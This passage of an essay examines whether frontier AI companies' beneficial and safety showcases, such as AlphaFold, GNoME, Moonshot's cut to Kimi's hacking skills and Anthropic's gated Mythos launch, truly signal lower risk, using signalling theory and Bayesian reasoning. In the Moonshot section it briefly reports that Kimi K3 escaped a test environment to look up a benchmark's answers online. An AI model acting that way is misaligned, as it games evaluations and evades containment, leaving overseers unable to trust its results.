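# Beneficial-use showcases and reputational cover at frontier AI companies

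## What a showcase is and what it is asked to prove

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best known, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Besides their models, they publicise scientific discoveries, work in clinics and schools, charitable grants and AI safety research. A showcase is a publicised project that a company presents as evidence of its social benefit or its care for safety. Showcases shape how people judge the companies, including how dangerous they think the companies' systems are. They may not give good grounds for those judgements, a problem that arose earlier in other industries.

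Chevron's oil refinery at El Segundo, in southern California, contains a preserve of about two acres for an endangered butterfly, the El Segundo blue. According to *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the web forum LessWrong, the company spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it as evidence of environmental stewardship. The post traces the spending claim to a book hostile to Chevron and allows in a footnote that the claim might be misleading, but it confirms that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

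The butterflies seem to have benefited from the arrangement, at least for a time. Chevron's *el segundo blue butterfly*, a company fact sheet, describes a fence, a consulting entomologist and more than 15,000 transplanted buckwheat plants, which the butterfly needs to survive. The Center for Biological Diversity's *El Segundo blue*, a conservation group's profile of the species, reports that the preserve's population grew from 400 in 1986 to between 5,000 and 7,000 in 1996, and credits intensive management. The population there fluctuates from dozens to a few thousand, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *5-year Review for El Segundo blue butterfly* (2021), and the species is still endangered.

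On 2 October 2025 a pipe failed in the same refinery and a fire burned until the next morning. Chevron's investigators found that the refinery had not known of any localised corrosion at the point of failure, because nobody had arranged to measure the pipe's thickness there. Inspections about three feet away had twice produced readings that met the company's own definition of a threat to the equipment's integrity, but nobody had written the recommendation that should have followed. The fire does not make the conservation work any less real, but a visitor could have counted the butterflies carefully and learned nothing about the pipe.

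### Five kinds of showcase

AI companies' showcases fall roughly into five kinds. In science, the standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In health and education, OpenAI has publicised its work with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where a model reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Philanthropy includes the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 pledge of $25 billion. Safety research includes Anthropic's interpretability work, which examines a model's internal activity to try to work out what the model is computing. The last kind is tools for defenders, such as Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for security flaws so maintainers can fix them before attackers use them.

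The kinds of showcase overlap (a charitable fund can pay for safety research), but they differ in how closely they relate to the company's own systems. AlphaFold is a specialised program, and its accuracy has little to do with how a general-purpose model behaves. Interpretability research studies the models directly, so outsiders have more reason to hope that it makes them safer, but they may also be more tempted to assume so without checking. Tools for defenders are hard to classify because the skill that finds a software flaw for a maintainer can also find it for an intruder.

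### Three claims in one announcement

Publicity for any of these projects can convey three claims at once: that the project does good, that the company means well, and that the company's systems are less dangerous than an onlooker might fear. Companies often leave the last claim unstated, and the audience infers it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A clinical trial can show whether patients benefit, and a count can show whether butterflies have multiplied. To judge intentions, which are harder to establish, an outsider would want to know what the company gave up for the project and what its managers said to one another about it. To judge danger, the outsider would have to examine what a model can do, how it behaves without supervision, who could steal it, and how the company responds when it finds a fault. A good result in Nairobi shows that one model helped clinicians in one setting,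 but it has little bearing on whether a later model would help somebody build a weapon.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's public writing makes these distinctions harder to see. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analyzed 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with the company's research publications, by counting ethical and safety vocabulary and grouping phrases by meaning. The website articles combined engineering reliability, governance, security and public engagement under a single notion of "AI safety", while the research publications kept them more separate. In 2024 the website articles used "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. The rare ethical language was mostly incidental, such as the reference to "ethical standards" in the Penda Health announcement.

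Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics washing, meaning that it uses ethics for show. Their counts are not enough to show this, because a company that writes "safety" where a philosopher would write "ethics" can still behave well or badly. The study leaves the comparison between statements and technical practice to future research. Its finding about blurred topics is more useful here. Readers of the website see one broad idea of safety, and a clinic project and a test for dangerous capabilities can both appear to contribute to it.

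### Benefit, risk reduction and reputational cover

Risk reduction here means a fall in the probability or severity of harm from the company's own systems. Benefits produced elsewhere do not count, however large. The two vary independently, so a company can produce benefits, reduce risk, do both or do neither.

| | Real risk reduction | Slight risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **Real benefit** | An interpretability tool that outside scientists use and that also exposes a fault in the company's model before release | AlphaFold's protein predictions; the butterfly preserve |
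| **Slight benefit** | Tighter control over who can copy a model; one more thickness gauge on a refinery pipe | A pledge with no staff, budget or audit behind it |

Work like the extra pipe gauge rarely becomes a showcase. It helps no patient and photographs badly, and publicising it might mean admitting that the gauge was missing. So the projects that reach the public are a poor sample of what a company does about risk, and a company with few showcases may be doing a great deal. Empty pledges attract critics quickly and are fairly easy to expose. Projects like AlphaFold and the preserve are harder to challenge, because every statement in the publicity about the proteins or the butterflies may be true. The error, if there is one, lies in what the audience infers about something else.

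A showcase provides reputational cover when it lowers its audience's estimate of a risk by more than it lowers the risk itself. The amount of cover is the difference between the two reductions. Suppose legislators put the chance of a serious accident at 10% before hearing of a project and at 6% afterwards, while the project actually cut the chance by one percentage point. The cover is then three percentage points. Nobody can measure the actual reduction this precisely for an AI company, so an observer can usually argue only that the perceived risk fell a lot and that there was little reason to think the actual risk did.

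The formula needs adjusting when a project reveals that a company was already safer than people thought, for instance by opening its procedures to inspection. Perceived risk then falls while actual risk stays the same, and the audience is right to change its mind. Cover is only the part of the fall in perceived risk that isn't justified by a reduction in actual risk or by accurate new information about the company.

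A showcase counts as cover if it leads people to think better of a company than they should, whatever the company's motive. *Safetywashing* gives the example of hotel bathroom signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably have a mildly positive net effect on the environment, and some of the people who put them up surely care about it, but they can still persuade guests that the hotel is greener than it is. Conversely, a company may fund a safety team purely for appearances and get a safer product. Defining cover by its effect is also more practical, because outsiders can sometimes find out what an audience came to believe but seldom what an executive intended.

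### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The term "greenwashing" also began with the towel signs. According to *What Is Greenwashing?* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined it in a 1986 essay. A hotel in Fiji had asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while it was expanding near sensitive island ecosystems.

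The word now covers both false claims and legitimate work used to distract from harm. Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars while fitting 11 million vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests. The cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and testing exposed the lie. In the same decade as Westerveld's essay, Chevron's People Do campaign promoted its work for wildlife while, according to NRDC, the company kept spilling oil in sensitive ecosystems. No test of the wildlife work would have refuted that campaign. NRDC counts even legitimate initiatives as greenwashing when companies use them to distract from the harm that makes up most of their business. The AI showcases above resemble Chevron's case much more than Volkswagen's.

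The term "ethics washing" applied the idea to technology policy. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes companies that present self-regulation and a shallow appearance of ethical conduct as reasons for governments not to regulate them. The article is equally concerned with "ethics bashing", an overreaction in which critics come to treat moral philosophy itself as a façade. Wilfley and colleagues draw on Bietti and the technology scholar Ben Green to warn that ethics invoked only as rhetoric can serve as reputational cover without binding anyone. By 2026 the term was common enough for Harcourt (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, to assume in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that most people knew it. Harcourt worries that criticism of AI can itself become a way for the rest of us to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody.

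Bietti's warning also applies to showcases. Dismissing the Nairobi clinics as mere public relations is much the same mistake as treating them as a safety test, because both use the answer to one question to settle another.

Two later terms, "machinewashing" and "safetywashing", are narrower. Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From greenwashing to machinewashing*, extend the older literature by analogy to misleading conduct around AI ethics, and try to identify where the analogy no longer holds. "Safetywashing" refers to work that someone presents as progress in AI safety although it adds little safety. A 2022 LessWrong post proposed the term, though one reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it in 2018. The post's example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer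 thought the plan more likely to do harm, but had spoken to nobody at the company and knew only what its website said. Ren and colleagues (2024) later used the term more technically, for safety benchmarks that largely measure general capability.

"AI washing" sounds like a related term but mostly refers to a different practice. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines it as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities. A firm does this when it relabels a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered", or sells a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work. Elsayed's typology also includes ethics pledges with no policy, board or audit behind them, so the term is not always limited to claims about capabilities. The distinction is still useful because AI washing misleads people about whether a product contains AI or how well it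 works, and nobody doubts that AlphaFold is AI or that it predicts protein structures.

### What approval is worth to an AI company

All these words imply that the company gains something from looking good. Organisation theorists call what it gains legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation's conduct is proper and acceptable. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a clinic approves of a company whose model catches the clinic's mistakes. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation does what is right. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand and taken for granted, as when a school treats a chatbot as ordinary equipment. A single health project could plausibly earn a company all three.

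*Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) describes legitimacy as a way to explain how organisations gain support and the resources they need to grow and survive. For AI companies, those resources come from at least four groups.

Regulators matter because governments are still writing the rules, and an official who regards a company as responsible may leave more to its discretion. Parviainen notes in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that critics have linked large technology companies' promotion of trustworthy AI to their resistance to new legislation. The paper also describes a "virtue economy" in which the companies buy ethics and university laboratories supply it. Customers can rarely inspect what they buy. Elsayed observes that outsiders find technical claims hard to verify. A hospital that cannot audit a model must therefore rely partly on its maker's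 reputation. Investors face a similar problem with larger sums at stake, since a ban, a lawsuit or a public backlash could cost them years of spending.

Recruits may be the group outsiders most easily overlook. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and many can choose their employer. Andreas Rasche, a business professor whom NRDC interviewed about greenwashing, says young people are less willing to work for companies that seem out of line with their values. He was talking about sustainability, but AI researchers are probably similar. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's emphasis on safety and alignment encouraged buy-in from technical teams, investors and partners, although they did not interview any of these people.

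These audiences can draw different conclusions from the same project. A health ministry might conclude from the Penda Health work that the product is useful, while an engineer with two job offers might conclude that OpenAI is a decent place to work. Both could be right and still have learned little about how OpenAI's next model will behave.

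## When a good project is evidence of lower risk

A company usually knows more than outsiders about how dangerous its models are. Its staff have seen the internal test results and know which safeguards failed, and they have little reason to volunteer bad news. An outsider who sees a clinic project or a safety laboratory has to infer from it what the company probably knows. Economists study when such inferences work in signaling theory, which they first developed to explain what employers learn from a college degree.

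### Spence's model of hiring

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. An able worker produces 2 units of value and a less able worker produces 1. Education makes neither more productive, but an able person needs half as much money and effort to get the same amount of it.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everybody else. If reaching it costs a less able worker 1.5 and an able worker half as much, only able workers enrol, because the wage gain is 1. Employers find that their graduates are the able ones, so they keep paying the premium, although nobody learned anything useful at college. The same thing happens at any threshold that costs a less able worker between 1 and 2. If it costs that worker 0.5, everybody enrols and employers can no longer use the degree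 to tell people apart.

Economists call an outcome separating when different types act differently, so observers can distinguish them, and pooling when the types act alike.

To apply this to AI, take two types of company: one whose systems carry a low risk of serious harm and one whose systems carry a high risk. Outsiders cannot see which is which. A reputation for safety replaces the higher wage, since it may bring lighter regulation, more customers and easier recruitment. A publicised project replaces the degree. The low-risk company takes on the project if the reward covers its cost, and the high-risk company copies it unless copying would cost more than the reward. The project therefore separates them only if:

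cost to the low-risk company < reward < cost to the high-risk company

### A grant programme and a gated launch

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $500 million to an AI company, and a programme of medical grants costs $50 million whether the company is safe or unsafe. If outsiders took the grants as proof of safety, either type of company would make a net gain of $450 million by funding them. Both types would therefore fund them, and outsiders who understood this would learn nothing about a company's safety from the grants.

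The companies might still keep paying. Suppose outsiders initially think any given company has a 30% chance of being low-risk, and the value of a reputation is proportional to that probability. An average reputation is then worth $150 million. A company that cancelled its grants while others continued might look as if it were hiding something and lose the whole amount, so $50 million is a reasonable price to avoid standing out. In this way, every company in an industry can end up funding good works even though the funding doesn't help outsiders tell which companies are low-risk.

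A safety-gated launch can be better evidence of lower risk. The company commits to withhold a model from general sale until outside testers have looked for certain dangerous behaviours and found none. Suppose this costs the low-risk company $300 million and the high-risk company $700 million. On balance, the low-risk company would gain $200 million and the high-risk company would lose $200 million, so only the low-risk company would make the commitment.

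The gap between those costs could arise if testing and delay cost either company $200 million and a failed test costs a further $1 billion in repairs and lost sales. If the low-risk company has a 10% chance of failing and the high-risk company a 50% chance, their expected costs are $300 million and $700 million. The penalty for failure accounts for the whole difference. If managers can quietly waive the gate after a bad result, the penalty disappears, both types face a cost of $200 million, and both will announce a gated launch.

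Expense alone is therefore weak evidence. A $400 million children's hospital would cost eight times as much as the grants but be no more informative, because both types would pay the same price and still come out ahead. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article on hiring and start-up investment, applies the same principle to job applications and pitches, treating them as credible only insofar as they demand knowledge and effort that some candidates have and others lack. In its experiments, giving candidates ChatGPT made employers and investors 4–9% less accurate overall, though accuracy improved for candidates from non-English-speaking countries. Making a signal easier to produce therefore does not always make it less informative, because the effect depends on which candidates find it easier.

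### How far one project should move an opinion

Real companies don't sort themselves as neatly as this. Some careful ones never get round to a project, and some careless ones take it on anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, deals with these partial cases:

P(low-risk | project) = P(project | low-risk) × P(low-risk) ÷ P(project)

P(project) is the share of all companies that run the project. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies are low-risk, so an outsider starts with a belief of 0.3 that any given company is low-risk. If 90% of the low-risk companies and 80% of the high-risk ones run a grant programme, that is 27 low-risk companies and 56 high-risk ones. An outsider who sees a company run a grant programme should put the chance that it is low-risk at 27 out of 83, or about 0.33. Now suppose that 90% of low-risk companies but only 10% of high-risk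 ones accept a gated launch. That is 27 low-risk companies and 7 high-risk ones, so seeing a company accept a gated launch should raise the outsider's belief to 27 out of 34, or about 0.79.

The low-risk companies behave the same way in both cases. The cases differ only in how many high-risk companies do the same, which companies almost never discuss in their own publicity.

The absence of a common project can be more informative than its presence. Only 3 of the 17 companies without a grant programme are low-risk, so when a company has no programme, the estimated probability that it is low-risk should fall from 0.3 to about 0.18. When a programme exists, the estimate rises only to 0.33. It would take about nineteen grant programmes to match the evidence from one gated launch, and only if each were independent evidence. Programmes from the same company are not independent when they are funded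 from the same communications budget.

*Signaling*, an entry in LessWrong's glossary, gives a definition by the blogger Yvain that covers both Spence's version and the Bayesian one: a signal is an action that is more likely, or less difficult or expensive, if the information it conveys is true. Difficulty and expense matter because they affect how likely each type of company is to act. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on them when judging AI companies, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and nobody has a list of which ones are low-risk. The practical question is whether a company with dangerous systems would have done the same project. Such a company probably would have built AlphaFold. Predicting protein structures took great skill, but a company planning to release its chatbots recklessly would have found it no harder.

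### Talk that costs nothing

Showcases usually come with statements about values and intentions, which are easy to make. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative. In its model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

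Suppose a company's true safety lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to match the rules to the true figure, while the company wants rules suited to a figure 0.05 higher. The company cannot credibly report an exact number, because it would always be tempted to add a little and the regulator would learn to subtract it. It can, however, credibly report a range. In a standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the most informative arrangement has three messages: "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The most flattering message covers the widest range. If the company wants rules suited to a figure 0.25 or more above the true one, its reports convey no information.

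Talk is therefore more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar, as Crawford and Sobel also concluded. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a completely honest exchange is possible when the two sides fully share interests, but the receiver might as well ignore the message when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

The interests of AI companies and regulators partly overlap. Both would like to avoid a disaster that kills people and bankrupts the company, so a company's private warning to a regulator about a shared threat deserves some belief. General reassurance deserves much less, because every company wants people to think it is safe, whether or not it is. If the phrase "safety is our priority" reliably won trust, every company would use it, and it would stop winning trust. This argument assumes that lying carries no penalty, which is an extreme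 case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case, known as cheap talk, at one end of a range, and models in which firms can withhold facts but not lie at the other. Legal penalties for false claims move a statement away from the cheap-talk end.

### Costly signals from AI companies

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

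The report was mainly about how governments and companies can avoid misreading one another. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or fails to deliver. It then described four mechanisms that the political scientist Kai Quek had earlier set out for international relations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The last column of the table below applies Spence's test to each.

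| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI | Would a high-risk company pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Promises to test and evaluate models | Yes, if it is likelier to break the promise and somebody notices |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities | Usually not; a building costs the same for everyone |
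| Instalment costs | In the future, over time | Continuing verification; accounting for chips in data centres | Yes, if repeated checks are likelier to expose its faults |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it | More interpretable AI models | Perhaps, if a safer company gets more use from what it built |

CSET's definition of a costly signal is looser than Spence's. A penalty for backing down distinguishes safer companies from dangerous ones only if the dangerous ones are more likely to back down, and sunk costs need not involve backing down. Spending money on a testing facility shows that a company can afford it, but to judge the company's risk, outsiders would also need to know what its staff test there and what happens to a model that fails.

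Experiments give the general idea some support. LEVYNA, a Czech research group, ran three studies with more than 2,200 people who could make costly gestures of commitment to a group. These gestures separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly when people were under time pressure. That result may not apply to companies, which plan their gestures over months and take advice from communications staff.

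The report's company cases date from the start of the chatbot boom. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing the model's risks and the tests it had run. Specialists received the card well, but the authors thought it had done less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. The launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview, but competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through internal review.

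Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. Imbrie and colleagues classed the potential loss of revenue as an instalment cost and argued that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

Spence's test gives a less clear ranking. A frank system card should hurt a company more if its faults are worse, as long as it has to admit them. Delaying a saleable chatbot costs any company revenue, and a company with a dangerous one might have lost just as much by waiting. Anthropic's delay is better evidence about its managers' priorities, because people who cared nothing about starting a race would have had less reason to give up the income. It would be reasonable to expect the same managers to accept some later delays too, but the decision is weak evidence about what was wrong with Claude.

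The comparison with Anthropic angered Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote in an email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He also wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". He had a point, because directors seldom criticise their own company in print and can lose their seat for doing so, which gives readers more reason to believe them than to believe a competitor. Toner defended the work as an academic paper.

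The board dismissed Altman that November, and he was back within days. Toner later alleged that after the paper came out, he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar account from The New Yorker, which cited a source familiar with the events. In 2026 another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled a board member about McCauley's view of removing Toner, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Toner attributes the dismissal to years of accumulated distrust, so the paper was probably not the main cause.

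### What Moonshot gave up

In a more recent case, the Beijing AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and modify the files that make it run, and Moonshot cannot recall them.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

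Moonshot had good reason to change the training itself. TechInformed reported that government testers had found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST, the US standards agency, had scored K3 at 32% on the ExploitBench test, above the previous leader among open-weight models. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals of dangerous requests. Teaching the model a skill it never fully learned is harder, though a determined group could try with its own training data.

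The cut does seem to have changed what Moonshot released. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says the company's stated aim was to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. On Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released one fell short of it, which fits that aim. Unlike education in Spence's signalling model, which taught students nothing useful, this signal altered the product. An outsider can give Moonshot credit for the change without deciding what sort of company it is.

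The cut is weaker evidence about the company, because Moonshot seems to have given up little by making it. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most customers want a model that writes software, so they apparently lost little. Moonshot may have lost some security firms that wanted the hacking skill, but a careless company with the same customers would have lost them too.

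Moonshot also had reasons to act that were unrelated to concern about hacking. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had drawn scrutiny by escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. About a week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding vulnerabilities, though this probably came too late to affect the training unless Moonshot expected it. A company under this much pressure might have made the cut whatever its managers believed, which brings the two probabilities in Bayes' rule closer together.

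The published figures count slightly in Moonshot's favour. A company that only wanted praise could have announced the drop from 90.5% to 81% and left out the 33.3%, which shows that the new model is far better at hacking than the old one even after the cut. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank but notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers without the weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let outsiders test the released model but not the unfiltered one. They would still have to take Moonshot's word for the size of the sacrifice. The figures also don't show what Moonshot would do if a similar cut took ten points off its coding score.

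### Where two types are too few

Real companies differ in many respects, not just the one that separates Spence's two types. Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks a lot like the gated launch in the example. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public because of the model's hacking skill. Selected partners got access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could fix flaws first. Pouladian (2026), in *Anthropic Just Built a Frontier Model They Cannot Afford to Run*, argued on the day of the announcement that the constraint was mainly hardware. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everybody, it would have given up little by keeping most customers out.

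Pouladian's theory may be wrong, but the possibility that it is right should make an outsider more cautious. In the example of 100 imaginary companies, 20 of the 70 high-risk ones might be short of chips, and 90% of those 20 might restrict their launches for that reason. The other 50 high-risk companies would restrict theirs 10% of the time, as before. An outsider would then see 27 low-risk companies and 23 high-risk ones with restricted launches, so the belief that such a company is low-risk should rise only to 0.54 instead of 0.79. The outsider could recover some of the difference by finding out how many chips a company has.

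Government involvement can also make the evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Such a restriction may lower risk as much as a voluntary one, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would behave if nobody asked.

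The same act can also mean different things to different people. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", which Axios took as a criticism of the Mythos rollout. Altman runs a competitor and had a motive to say this, but a customer could sincerely agree, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds very capable. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this dependence on context among the problems of judging good behaviour from signals, along with signals being easy to fake and their meaning drifting under bad incentives. If restricted launches start to attract investors, more companies will restrict launches, and the practice will become less informative.

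The employers in Spence's model saw how each graduate worked out, so an employer who overvalued degrees would eventually notice. AI regulators lack this feedback because serious AI accidents are, one hopes, rare. A regulator could trust the wrong sort of project for years before discovering the mistake, and might discover it through a disaster.

Wealth also affects how much a company can spend on good projects, so if outsiders judge companies by that spending, they will mostly be sorting them by how rich they are. KTVU's *Live updates* on the Musk trial put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. A $50 million grant programme is about one part in 17,000 of that, but a careful start-up might be unable to afford one.

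The reward for looking safe grows with the company too. If a reputation for safety added 1% to OpenAI's value, it would be worth about $8.5 billion. The gated launch in the example has an expected cost of $700 million for a high-risk company, so it would no longer deter that company. If the chances of failing the test stayed the same, the penalty for failure would have to rise from $1 billion to almost $17 billion to deter it.

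## Whether a beneficial or safety project lowers the company's own risk

A project can lower risk while revealing little about the company behind it, as Moonshot's cut to its model's hacking skills did. So even when careless companies would fund the same project as careful ones, an outsider can still ask what it does to the systems the company builds. Four questions cover most of this:

1. Is the benefit real? Somebody should have measured an outcome that matters, preferably somebody the company does not pay.
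2. Is the benefit additional? Additionality is the part of a benefit that would not have occurred without the project.
3. Does the project act on a hazard that the company's own systems create?
4. Does the same work make those systems more capable, or bring them to market sooner?

An outsider can judge how much good a project does from the answers about benefit and additionality. Only the answers about hazard and capability bear on the company's own risk, and one can indicate lower risk while the other indicates higher risk.

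### AlphaFold

Before AlphaFold, working out the shape of a single protein could take months or years of laboratory work and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had published about 130,000 unique structures this way since the 1970s. In 2021 Google DeepMind began releasing AlphaFold 2's predictions in a free database, which now covers more than 200 million proteins.

Two large evaluations have tried to measure what biologists gained from AlphaFold 2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, including those who adopted other recent advances. The AlphaFold group submitted experimentally determined structures at a rate 45–49% higher than the baseline, but published only about 2.5% more papers.

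Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate of experimental structure determination had hardly changed across the field. Only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their main sample had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Hill and Stein used these as a comparison group because they gained little from a prediction. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 15–40% relative to this group. Early drug research showed no similar rise after three years, although the data were noisy and drug companies often keep such experiments private.

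The two findings on experimental structures can both be right. If the busiest laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, its users would submit more structures than non-users even if the field's total stayed level. Hill and Stein cite a study which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but matching can only account for recorded differences. The field-wide figure is probably the better guide to what AlphaFold added.

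The more flattering figure comes from the evaluation that DeepMind supported. Innovation Growth Lab, which employs Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, says on its project page, *Impacts of AI in Science*, that it was commissioned to do the work, with support from Google DeepMind, and kept full control of the method, analysis and report. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the result "an independent analysis". Control over the method protects an evaluation from crude interference, but a sponsor can still choose which of its projects to have evaluated. Hill and Stein name no funder in their acknowledgements. Both teams found that AlphaFold helped basic research, so the funding raises more doubt about the size of the benefit than about whether it exists.

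Without AlphaFold 2, much of the benefit would probably have taken at least some years longer to arrive. Researchers had held regular contests in protein structure prediction since 1994, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020 surprised many of them, though somebody else might eventually have matched it.

AlphaFold is a specialised program, so it does not address any hazard from DeepMind's general-purpose models, and it probably doesn't make them much more capable either. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026. The project is valuable to biologists, but Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) mentions tensions within Google over its commercial returns.

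### The dispute over GNoME's crystals

The benefit of another DeepMind project, GNoME, is in dispute. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that might be useful in future technologies. GNoME learned from existing physics calculations to predict which arrangements of atoms would be stable, then checked its best predictions with further calculations and learned from the results.

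In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) searched the predictions for compounds that were new, possible to make and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. About 11% of the 384,870 entries in the stable list contained highly radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and plutonium. They also found a known analogue for each of ten randomly chosen entries.

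Many of the predicted crystals look new because the physics calculations assume absolute zero, where each element settles into its own positions in the crystal. Chemists make most of these compounds at high temperatures, where two similar metals, such as hafnium and zirconium, tend to mix at random over the same positions. The calculation therefore produces an ordered crystal that looks new, but a chemist would get a variation on a familiar one. A 2025 feature in Nature reports an estimate by the chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues that 80–84% of the stable predictions would be disordered in reality. Cubuk, who has since left DeepMind, accepted that many would be, and said the tool was mainly meant to point towards compounds worth investigating.

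Cheetham and Seshadri's sample of ten random entries is small. If a quarter of the list had no known analogue, all ten would still have analogues about 6% of the time, so the sample does not rule out tens of thousands of more original structures. They also acknowledge that a new combination of elements in a known type of structure can be a real discovery.

DeepMind told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. A spokesperson quoted by Silicon Republic said the company stood by "all claims" in the paper. The 700 successes show that some of GNoME's predictions are right, but not how often, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. In one well-documented later success, *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, Naganuma and Kitagawa (2026) melted the four elements together, annealed the result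 for four days and obtained a magnetic compound with the predicted structure.

Robotic synthesis has gone less smoothly. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab counted a number of GNoME compounds as successes, but according to *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026), more than 65% of them lacked the predicted ordering and were more plausibly known materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led A-Lab, told Nature that chemists typically count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "new", a word on which DeepMind's announcement depended heavily.

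GNoME's benefit is real but probably much smaller than the headline number of 2.2 million crystals. The size of that benefit has little effect on DeepMind's own risk. Even if every crystal turned out to be new and useful, Google's Gemini models would be just as easy to misuse.

### The clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health's assistant, AI Consult, shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In both studies below, AI Consult used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

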